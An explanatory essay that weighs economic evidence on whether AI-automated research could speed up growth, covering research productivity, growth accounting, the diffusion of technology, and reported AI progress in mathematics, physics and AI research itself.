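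The data don't measure ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. As the number of graduates grew, their earnings became more unequal, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able. Researchers who left for other work had also been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. From these patterns, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, or about 1.2% a year. In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the data to 2021 and put the fall at 53%.

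The number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, but research effort grew by only 1.4% after allowing for lower ability. If TFP grew by 1.5% a year, this correction raises the returns from 0.58 (1.5/2.6) to almost 1.1 (1.5/1.4). Applying the same proportional correction to the older estimate of 1/3 gives about 3/5, the figure that Trammell and Korinek attribute to Ekerdt and Wu.

The gap between 0.6 and 1.1 matters because the threshold for hyperbolic growth when only research is automated is also about 0.6. Ekerdt and Wu start from a higher uncorrected figure because they count American researchers since 1960, while Bloom and colleagues use research spending since the 1930s, which grew much faster.

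Counting only American researchers probably makes the returns look too high, since American firms also use foreign ideas. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015, or about 3.6% a year. If their average ability fell as fast as Ekerdt and Wu estimate for Americans, research effort grew by 2.4% a year. TFP growth of 1.5% a year would then imply returns of about 0.6, which is again close to the threshold.

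The estimated fall in ability may be too large, because Ekerdt and Wu assume that the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates came from the changing mix of people. If new technology or changes in pay-setting also widened the gaps, ability fell by less. However, their model predicts that graduates' earnings advantage would have been 32% higher if their average ability had not declined, and an independent estimate of 30% supports this. Some correction for falling ability seems justified, but its size is uncertain.

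### What firms' own records show

Studies of individual firms have challenged the claim that ideas are getting harder to find at all. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use four decades of American data and find that firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research. Firms whose patenting grows faster also see faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. The researchers therefore conclude that the slowdown originates outside firms' research.

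This conflicts less with Bloom and colleagues' results than it might seem from the two papers' titles. Fort and colleagues relate growth in productivity to growth in patents. If a firm must keep increasing its patenting to keep raising its productivity, and patenting takes research, then steady progress may still require ever more research, as in semi-endogenous models. The two teams disagree more clearly about why growth has slowed.

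EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* uses this finding to question whether adding many AI researchers would address the real constraint on growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If something like that is holding firms back, automating research would not remove it. But a steady link between patents and productivity also supports the case for automating research, because it implies that additional inventions would help firms as much as they did in the 1980s.

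Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and they can patent smaller steps than they used to. The steady link between patents and productivity is evidence against a large decline in the value of patents, but it doesn't show how much of a firm's gain came at its competitors' expense.

Figures for single firms can overstate the value of research to the whole economy, perhaps seriously, because one firm's new ideas can make its rivals' technologies obsolete. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which covers American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, finds that research raised firms' productivity by increasing amounts, but that innovations also became obsolete sooner, apparently because new ideas displaced rivals' technologies faster. Figures for the whole economy avoid this error, but they mix the effects of research with those of everything else that changes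 productivity.

### New products in place of exhausted ones

Case studies of corn or transistors have a different weakness, because each follows only one kind of product. A study of film cameras, for example, would have missed the switch to digital. Aghion and colleagues call discovering new products "research" and gradually improving existing ones "development", and most of Bloom and colleagues' case studies measure development in this sense.

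Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection and considered an extreme case in which nobody can improve existing products, so all growth comes from new ones. If finding new products were no harder than before, economy-wide research productivity should have stayed constant, but it fell 41-fold. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the listed companies in the data, even though such companies can move into new products.

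Neither reply is conclusive. The figure for the whole economy could reflect ideas getting harder to find or researchers being spread over more products, as in the second-wave models. A listed company's sales depend on its competitors as well as its inventions. The case studies do suggest that if AI could only improve today's products, improving some of them would soon get steeply harder. How much new products would help depends on how easily AI could discover them.

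### Would AI face the same difficulty?

Every estimate of β so far is based on research led by people. Ideas get harder to find partly because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Some of the difficulty may also come from the limits of human minds, which AI might not share.

Martin Weitzman proposed in 1998 that new ideas come from combining old ones. A field with 100 ideas has 4,950 possible pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. On this account, the raw material for new ideas becomes more plentiful over time, and the difficulty lies in searching through it.

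Specialists search only some of the possible combinations of ideas in their field. Suppose a field has 200 ideas and each of ten people masters 20 of them, with no overlap. Together they know the whole field, but working alone they can examine only 190 pairs each, or 1,900 in total. More than 90% of the pairs combine ideas from two people's specialities, so finding them depends on specialists talking to each other. A single AI system that knew all 200 ideas could consider every pair, and larger combinations as well. This is why automated research could face a lower β in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model.

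The advantage shrinks if most combinations are useless and only an experiment can identify the good ones. AI would then produce a long list of candidates for people to test in laboratories. The advantage would be greatest where AI can check an idea by thinking or calculating, as in mathematics.

Human researchers must also learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, and attributed both trends to a growing burden of knowledge. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career, while research productivity in the American economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Narrower specialisation and the work of coordinating larger teams could account for more of the decline, but nobody has measured how much.

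Patent records fit this account. In Ekerdt and Wu's later appendix, inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu read this as a sign of falling ability but acknowledge that the burden of knowledge may explain part of it. The two explanations have similar implications for AI, because copies of a capable system keep both its ability and what it has learned.

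These arguments give good reason to expect a lower β for AI, but they don't establish how much lower. They also apply only to the part of the difficulty that comes from human limitations. If the best remaining improvements to a drug or an engine are small, knowing more and working faster will not make them larger.

### If the stock of ideas is finite

If β is constant, enough research can always double technology again. Trammell and Korinek note that if the pool of technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without bound, until technology stops growing.

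Individual technologies clearly have limits. A wheat field cannot store more energy than the sunlight that falls on it, and engineers cannot make a working transistor smaller than an atom. It is much harder to say whether the economy as a whole has a limit, because people can switch technologies and invent products that nobody wants yet.

Past growth is weak evidence of how far technology can improve, because a distant limit would barely have slowed growth so far. Suppose that a limit slows growth in proportion to the share of technology's maximum level already reached. At a tenth of the maximum, growth would be only 10% slower than without a limit. Economists could not distinguish that slowdown from the effects of other causes, even though technology could improve only another tenfold.

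Automated research would reach such a limit sooner. At 1% a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 230 years. The thousandfold increase in research effort considered earlier would cut this to 33 years (with λ at 1 and β at 3), or somewhat longer if progress slows near the limit. Once technology reached the limit, no feedback loop could keep growth accelerating.

If the stock of ideas were finite, human researchers would eventually get almost as far without AI. AI would bring the same technologies sooner, by about two centuries in this example.

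## What past growth shows about research, capital and the spread of new technology

Even if useful ideas never run out, finding them faster might add little to growth if most growth comes from other sources. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most growth does come from other sources. They agree that new technology is essential in the long run, but attribute only about a fifth of recent American productivity growth to formal research and development.

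### How much growth came from research

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States between 1988 and 2022. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for 0.8 percentage points of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the figures, attributes 0.2 points of that TFP growth to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett use an estimate from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) that government research accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points.

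| Source of growth in output per hour | Points a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | 50% |
| Private research | 0.2 | 11% |
| Government research | 0.2 | 11% |
| Other TFP growth, such as better management and learning on the job | 0.4 | 21% |
| Remainder, mainly a more skilled workforce | about 0.15 | 8% |

Americans invest about $5 trillion a year in capital, while private firms spend about $1 trillion on research. This five-to-one ratio matches the ratio between the contributions of capital deepening and private research in the table.

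Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI would add more to the economy by taking over ordinary work than by doing research. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they think a 1% increase in research raises it by about a fifth as much. Firms also capture little of the value of their own research, because others learn from it, so they would have more reason to use AI elsewhere.

Erdil and Barnett nevertheless think that a technology that fully automated research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Three extra points would raise growth from 2% to 5%, so income would double in 14 years instead of 35.

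Broad automation also includes physical work, which needs robots. Without them, AI could take over only the cognitive part of production. Jones and Tonetti calculated that even an unlimited supply of cognitive work would raise GDP just once, by a little under 20%. Three extra percentage points of annual growth from research would raise GDP by more than that after about six years, if they lasted that long.

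Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI could take over research before most other jobs. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of a medical scientist's 14 main tasks. But the other eight include planning and directing studies, which requires sustained, independent work, not physical labor. The rising share of research that AI does at Anthropic suggests that it has since become much better at such work, at least in software.

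### What the accounting leaves out

BLS's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the figure of 0.2 points for private research measures only spillovers, the gains that pass from the firm that paid for the research to other firms. According to an earlier BLS note, the firm's own gains already appear under the growth of inputs, because productivity statistics count the labour and capital it uses in research as inputs.

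Another official series, FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, measures how much the growth of research relative to hours worked has added to labour productivity. The index rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 100 in 2017, about 0.1% a year. Adding this to the 0.4 points above brings research's contribution to about 0.5 points, or a quarter of growth in output per hour.

By contrast, the December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper slightly lowers the estimated share of TFP growth that comes from government research, from one quarter to one fifth. They also estimate that non-defence government research earns returns of 140–210%, and conclude that governments spend far too little on it. If they are right, research contributes a small share of growth partly because so little of it is done.

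A larger correction is for capital deepening, since better technology makes more investment worthwhile. In *Accounting for Growth*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) attribute a large part of the growth in American capital to technological progress for this reason. To include that extra investment, we can divide the 0.5 points from research by labour's 60% share of income, which gives about 0.8 points, or a little over 40% of growth in output per hour. The same correction raises the contribution of better management and learning on the job, so research still accounts for less than half.

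Erdil and Barnett anticipate the objection that the data undercount research. They reply that Bloom and colleagues assume research caused all TFP growth, and that even those estimates imply that 1% more research raises output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

However, increasing research by 1% takes far fewer workers than increasing other labour by 1%. Erdil and Barnett note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. The AI workers needed to enlarge the ordinary workforce by 1% would therefore enlarge the research workforce by 20%. The table compares the eventual gains in output, using their estimate of the effect of research (0.12% more output for each 1% more research) and the higher estimate (0.3%).

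| AI workers, as a share of the ordinary workforce | All in ordinary jobs | All in research, lower estimate | All in research, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 6% | 14% | 39% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% | 149% |

On Erdil and Barnett's own figures, the first AI workers would add several times as much to output in research as in ordinary jobs. Ordinary jobs would overtake research only when there were nearly as many AI workers as people working now. The comparison favors research by assuming that laboratories get more equipment as they get more researchers and by ignoring how long research takes to pay off, but it also favors ordinary jobs by assuming that AI can do all of them, including the physical ones.

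Research's share of past growth is a weak guide to what automated research could do, because it reflects what research achieved when it employed a few per cent of the workforce, rather than what ten times as many researchers would achieve.

### Technology that arrives in new equipment

When the economist Robert Solow developed growth accounting in 1957, he assumed that new technology improves old and new equipment alike, as a better way of organising a factory might. Three years later, he criticised this assumption, writing that many innovations "need to be embodied in new kinds of durable equipment" before they have any effect. Some economists call such capital-embodied technology investment-specific.

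Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, found that technological progress embodied in equipment accounted for most of America's postwar growth. They used prices to measure this progress. If equipment makers improve their technology faster than other producers, equipment of a given quality becomes cheaper relative to other goods. The rate at which its relative price falls measures the extra progress embodied in equipment.

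Greenwood and Jovanovic apply the same method to the postwar decades, when the relative price of equipment fell by about 4% a year. Long-run growth in output per hour is then

growth = (z + 0.17 × q) / 0.7

Here q is the rate of progress in equipment (4% a year) and z is the rate of disembodied progress, which makes all inputs more productive (0.38% a year). Equipment receives 17% of income and labour 70%. As before, dividing by labour's share allows for the extra investment. This gives growth of about 1.5% a year, with equipment contributing 0.97 points and disembodied progress 0.54. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that equipment accounts for 63% of growth and disembodied progress for 35%.

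Buildings improve too, but nobody publishes quality-adjusted prices for them. In the Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999), Michael Gort, Jeremy Greenwood and Peter Rupert therefore estimated the improvement from rents. In a sample of 200 American office buildings, rents were about 1.5% lower for each year of a building's age, and they inferred from this that new buildings improve by about 1% a year. They attributed 37% of economic growth to better equipment, 15% to better buildings and 48% to disembodied progress, meaning progress that doesn't depend on new equipment or buildings.

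By these estimates, between half and two thirds of growth came from technology that people had to build and install. The estimates are not independent, because Greenwood worked on all three studies and each relies on the same price data. This kind of technology also seems to have mattered much more since the 1980s than in the 1950s and 1960s.

Technology built into equipment weakens Erdil and Barnett's distinction between research and capital deepening. Official statistics adjust at least partly for equipment quality, so a firm that spends the same amount on faster computers every few years appears to own more and more capital. Growth accounting attributes its rising output to capital deepening, even though research made the computers faster.

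It also shows how better technology can ease a shortage of capital. In the formula, doubling the rate of progress in equipment from 4% to 8% a year would raise long-run growth from 1.5% to 2.5%. People could keep investing the same share of their income, because the same money would buy better machines each year. But it would take time for the new machines to replace the old.

### How long it takes to replace equipment

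Suppose inventors suddenly make every kind of new equipment twice as efficient as the old. Each year, 7% of the old equipment wears out, and the total stock grows by 3%. Gross investment, which covers both replacement and growth, is therefore 10% of the stock. After t years, the share of equipment that is new is

1 − e^(−0.10 × t)

If gross investment doubles to 20% of the stock, the 0.10 becomes 0.20.

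| Years after the invention | New equipment, with investment at 10% of the stock | New equipment, with investment at 20% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 5 | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 63% | 86% |
| 20 | 86% | 98% |

Because new equipment is twice as efficient, the average efficiency of the stock rises by the same percentages. At the lower rate of investment, half of the possible gain would take seven years. But the first year's gain would still be large. If capital receives 40% of income and its elasticity of substitution with labour is 1, a 10% rise in the efficiency of equipment raises output by almost 4%, about twice as much as the economy normally grows in a year.

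Doubling investment to 20% of the capital stock would cost $14 trillion a year, or about half of American output, based on the $70 trillion stock that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Unless robots did some of the work, people would also have to make and install twice as much equipment.

The example treats all capital alike, but different kinds wear out at different speeds. Greenwood and Jovanovic assume that 12.4% of equipment wears out each year. At that rate, and with the same 3% growth, 54% of equipment would be new after five years. Buildings last much longer, so an invention that requires a new kind of factory would spread more slowly.

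Firms can also scrap equipment before it wears out, but Greenwood and Jovanovic explain that they usually wait because the old machine is already paid for. It is worth keeping until its running costs exceed the full cost of buying and running a new one. A small improvement will rarely justify early replacement, but a very large one might. If automated research produced much better machines, firms would replace their old ones sooner, as far as equipment makers could meet the demand.

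Research would presumably keep improving equipment. If new machines improve by 4% a year and gross investment is 10% of the stock, the average machine is about 71% as efficient as the newest. If new machines instead improved by 20% a year, the average machine would eventually be only a third as efficient as the newest, but from then on it would also improve by 20% a year. Slow replacement therefore delays the benefits of faster research and makes them smaller at any given time.

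### How long inventions took to spread

The replacement example assumes that people buy the latest equipment whenever they invest. Historically, people often took decades to start using an invention. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

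In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They infer when each technology arrived in a country from how its use grew there afterwards. The lag averages 41 years but varies widely.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
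| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies generally spread faster. According to Fink and colleagues, a technology invented a century after another takes about two thirds less time to reach a country, or about half as much time within advanced economies. The individual figures are rough, since only 57% of the country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates.

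Inventions that need new equipment don't always spread slowly. Mobile companies had to install new equipment for 4G, but could often put it on their existing masts. Electricity, by contrast, needed power stations, cables and rewired factories. The medical procedures needed relatively little new equipment, yet they took more than a decade to spread, probably because surgeons had to learn them and hospitals had to organise around them.

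Some of these lags also include further research. The 56-year lag for solar power starts with the first silicon solar cell, which was far too expensive for ordinary electricity generation. Engineers spent much of the next half-century making solar cells cheaper. The lag for electric cars starts with a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973, which was also far from a car that most drivers would buy. Automated research could shorten the research part of these lags, though some of the cost reductions came from manufacturing experience.

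New technologies take time to spread among users. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 265 innovations that took an average of 41 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. In the United States, steam locomotives took 54 years to do this, while diesel locomotives, which could run on existing railways, took 12. An invention that eventually raises output by 5% adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth if it spreads over 41 years, and 0.5 points if it spreads over ten.

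Another measure of the delay comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens's results on government research, summarised in *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One-Quarter of Business Sector TFP Growth* (2023) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. After Congress increased funding for non-defence research, total factor productivity (TFP) in the business sector showed no significant change for seven years. By the fifteenth year, it was 0.2% higher. The delay includes the time it took to spend the money and do the research, which AI might shorten greatly, and the time firms took to apply the results.

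Faster technological progress could even slow measured productivity growth at first. In 1996, Hornstein and Krusell described how this might happen. People use new equipment badly until they have learned how it works, so when technology advances faster, they spend more of their time on equipment they don't yet understand.

Greenwood and Jovanovic simulate an economy in which progress in equipment speeds up from 3.5% to 5% a year. Labour productivity falls below its old path and takes about 30 years to overtake it, or about 20 if the simulation leaves out the time needed to learn to use the new technology. These delays follow largely from the model's assumptions, including that half of potential users take 25 years to adopt the new technology. The simulation shows that slow learning and adoption could hide an acceleration for a long time, but not that this would happen with technologies that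 spread as fast as the internet.

Learning to use new technologies is also expensive. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite an estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on introducing new technologies as on research. If research became free and nothing else changed, the total cost of inventing and introducing technologies would fall by less than 5%. But introducing a technology involves new machines and a great deal of training, planning and reorganisation. AI could help with the last three without robots, and would then speed up the spread of inventions as well as their discovery.

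### Ideas that need no new equipment

Some ideas can raise output using equipment that people already own. Developers could use better AI algorithms, for example, on the chips they already had, but they had to buy new chips to benefit from advances in hardware. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports that a $349 graphics processor could perform 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007. By 2024, one costing $299 could perform 15.1 trillion, about 50 times as many.

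Software can reach users almost immediately, but firms may take much longer to change how they work. Baily and colleagues report that in March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, only about 17% of American firms in a large Census Bureau survey used any form of AI. Large companies used it much more.

Better ways of operating existing machines also need little investment. The Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in Massachusetts installed no new equipment between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3% a year, or almost 60% in total. The workers and managers apparently learned to get more out of the same machines. The gain from such learning seems smaller in modern American industry. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 2,000 firms, which found that learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first 14 years, or about 1% a year.

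AI might find such improvements sooner by analysing records from many plants at once. It would still have to learn how each plant behaves, and some changes can only be tested by running the machines differently. Better operation also has limits. The cotton mill, for example, could not have become a hundred times as productive with the looms of 1836.

Disembodied progress, which contributed between 35% and 48% of growth by the estimates above, gives a rough idea of how much ideas like these have mattered. If AI tripled the rate of disembodied progress in Greenwood and Jovanovic's formula and equipment improved no faster than before, long-run growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.6% a year. But disembodied progress also includes changes in management and regulation that have little to do with research, so tripling the research behind it would probably have a smaller effect.

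New uses for existing drugs don't require new factories or equipment either, as long as manufacturers can make enough of the drug. In June 2020, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, reduced deaths among severely ill Covid patients. Doctors could prescribe it immediately. An AI system might have suggested the drug in minutes, but showing that it worked took a trial with thousands of patients.

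## Results from fields that need few physical experiments

A mathematical proof needs no trial, unlike a new use for a drug. People can check a proof by reading it, and a computer can check it line by line if the author writes it in a suitable language. Mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics therefore come closest to research without physical work. AI research comes next, since its experiments run on computers. If automating thought did not speed up these fields, it would be unlikely to speed up any others.

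### Open problems in mathematics

Since the middle of 2026, AI agents (AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves) have solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Some of the people who set agents to work on open problems had no formal training in mathematics.

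*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author djbinder, measures the wider pace by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The annual rate over those six months was therefore 16 times that of the best earlier year and at least 70 times the earlier average.

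Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a great many cases, but most of AI's results were of other kinds.

The count is an imperfect measure of progress. Some problems are mentioned often because other work depends on them, and others because they are easy to state. The list is also fixed, so at the recent pace the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months, and the count would then fall to zero even if mathematics were advancing as fast as ever. Mathematicians built up this backlog over many decades, and AI may be clearing the easier problems first. Under the ideas production function, a sudden jump in research effort leads to a burst like this and then a slowdown, but six months of data is too little to tell how soon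 the slowdown will come.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra and colleagues tested agents on the kind of calculation physicists do in their research. They asked specialists for problems that were relevant to current work, easy to check and impossible to look up. Some contributors supplied results from their notes they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers.

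One problem adapts a paper about black holes in five dimensions. The agent has to find the right equations, rework them for four dimensions and solve them numerically. The work took one of the paper's authors about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people with the right expertise would have needed several days.

Chandra and colleagues gave the agents no hints. They asked for answers as hard-to-guess numbers so that grading could be automatic. They ran each agent once with internet access and once without. The costs below are at list prices.

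| Agent | Problems solved with internet access, out of 50 | Problems solved without it | Cost per problem with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved that problem either. Each agent was run only once, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

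Other tests support the same conclusion. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, and the strongest model got more than 95% of them right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-grade the leading physics benchmarks and found that the best models scored close to the maximum and that some of the original grading was faulty.

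If a physicist costs $500 a day, Astra did such work for about 0.5% of the price. Yet Chandra and colleagues report that, as of October 2026, agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A well-defined calculation comes late in a project, after someone has found a question worth asking and turned it into something they can calculate. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and when asked to propose new problems, they dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers stress that these are impressions they could not quantify.

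In Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory with a fixed budget, making calculations free and instant speeds up research at most fourfold if they take half of a theorist's time and money. The remaining tasks are also mental, so better AI could take them over without robots.

The contrast with mathematics is probably because mathematicians had already stated their open problems precisely, so AI could start at the stage where it is strongest. Physicists also want theories that are true of the physical world, so someone eventually has to make observations to test them.

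### How much AI research has sped up

In AI research, a computer can run the experiment and often score the result. Three leading developers have released evidence on how much their own AI speeds up this work, and the findings range from no clear acceleration to a doubling.

When researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate in monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

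An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), reported that agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Agents still often needed help with longer tasks. Over the preceding six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Judging how far agents have taken over AI research requires a full list of AI researchers' tasks. O\*NET, the standard American database of jobs and their tasks, is too general for this. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version of a more detailed list, with more than 60 tasks in six stages: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). It acknowledges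 that the ratings are subjective and that future AI may not need to do every task, such as writing memos for colleagues.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these stages. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of it. This may understate planning's importance, since a decision about what to work on can be one sentence long.

The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's results instead. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to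 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

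In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capability had kept rising without significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

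### Why the laboratories' figures differ

Unlike the other two, OpenAI's figures describe stages of the work rather than its results. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, presumably ones the agents have a good chance of completing, so a 46% success rate does not mean that AI does 46% of the research. Google DeepMind's experience shows how far the stages and the results can diverge. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its counts of code and experiments.

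METR and Google DeepMind both measured results, but used different indices and models. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

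Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new technique such as step-by-step reasoning can produce a burst of progress even if people invented it without AI's help.

The companies may also differ in how much they rely on AI, and that reliance is changing quickly. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). Either AI's role had grown within weeks, or he was using a looser standard than the October report.

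The results at Anthropic are the best evidence so far that automating part of research can speed up the whole. The size of the effect is consistent with an earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times some months later. But Lorica cautions that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so AI's real-world abilities may have improved less than this evidence suggests.

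### Computing power as the physical input

AI researchers test an idea by training or running models, which takes chips and electricity. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

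Chips are scarce enough that OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for them. In August, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure computers. In the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

In their Epoch AI essay comparing research with broad automation, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI would soon be unable to accelerate its own progress through software alone, because researchers need data from experiments and more thinking can only partly replace it. Once chips became scarce, somebody would have to do the physical work of making and installing more.

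How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They calculated that at this value, a feedback loop in software would die out before making AI ten times as efficient.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose thinking and experiments each account for half the cost of research, and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. The table shows how much research effort rises as AI does more of the thinking.

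| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times as much thinking | Research effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | about 330 | no limit |

If the elasticity is 0.7, effort rises at most fivefold. If returns to software research are also about 1, software eventually becomes about five times as efficient as it would otherwise be, less than the factor of ten that Erdil and Barnett mention. But the result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity, and it isn't obvious that factories are a good guide to AI laboratories.

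Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity directly in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other. This method gives an elasticity of about 2.6, so a shortage of chips would not stop the feedback loop.

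Their other estimate assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the most advanced models of the day. These models grew so fast that companies could run few additional experiments of that size per researcher, even with much more computing power. The elasticity is then close to zero, which means extra thinking achieves almost nothing without more chips. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, which 11 years of data from four companies cannot settle.

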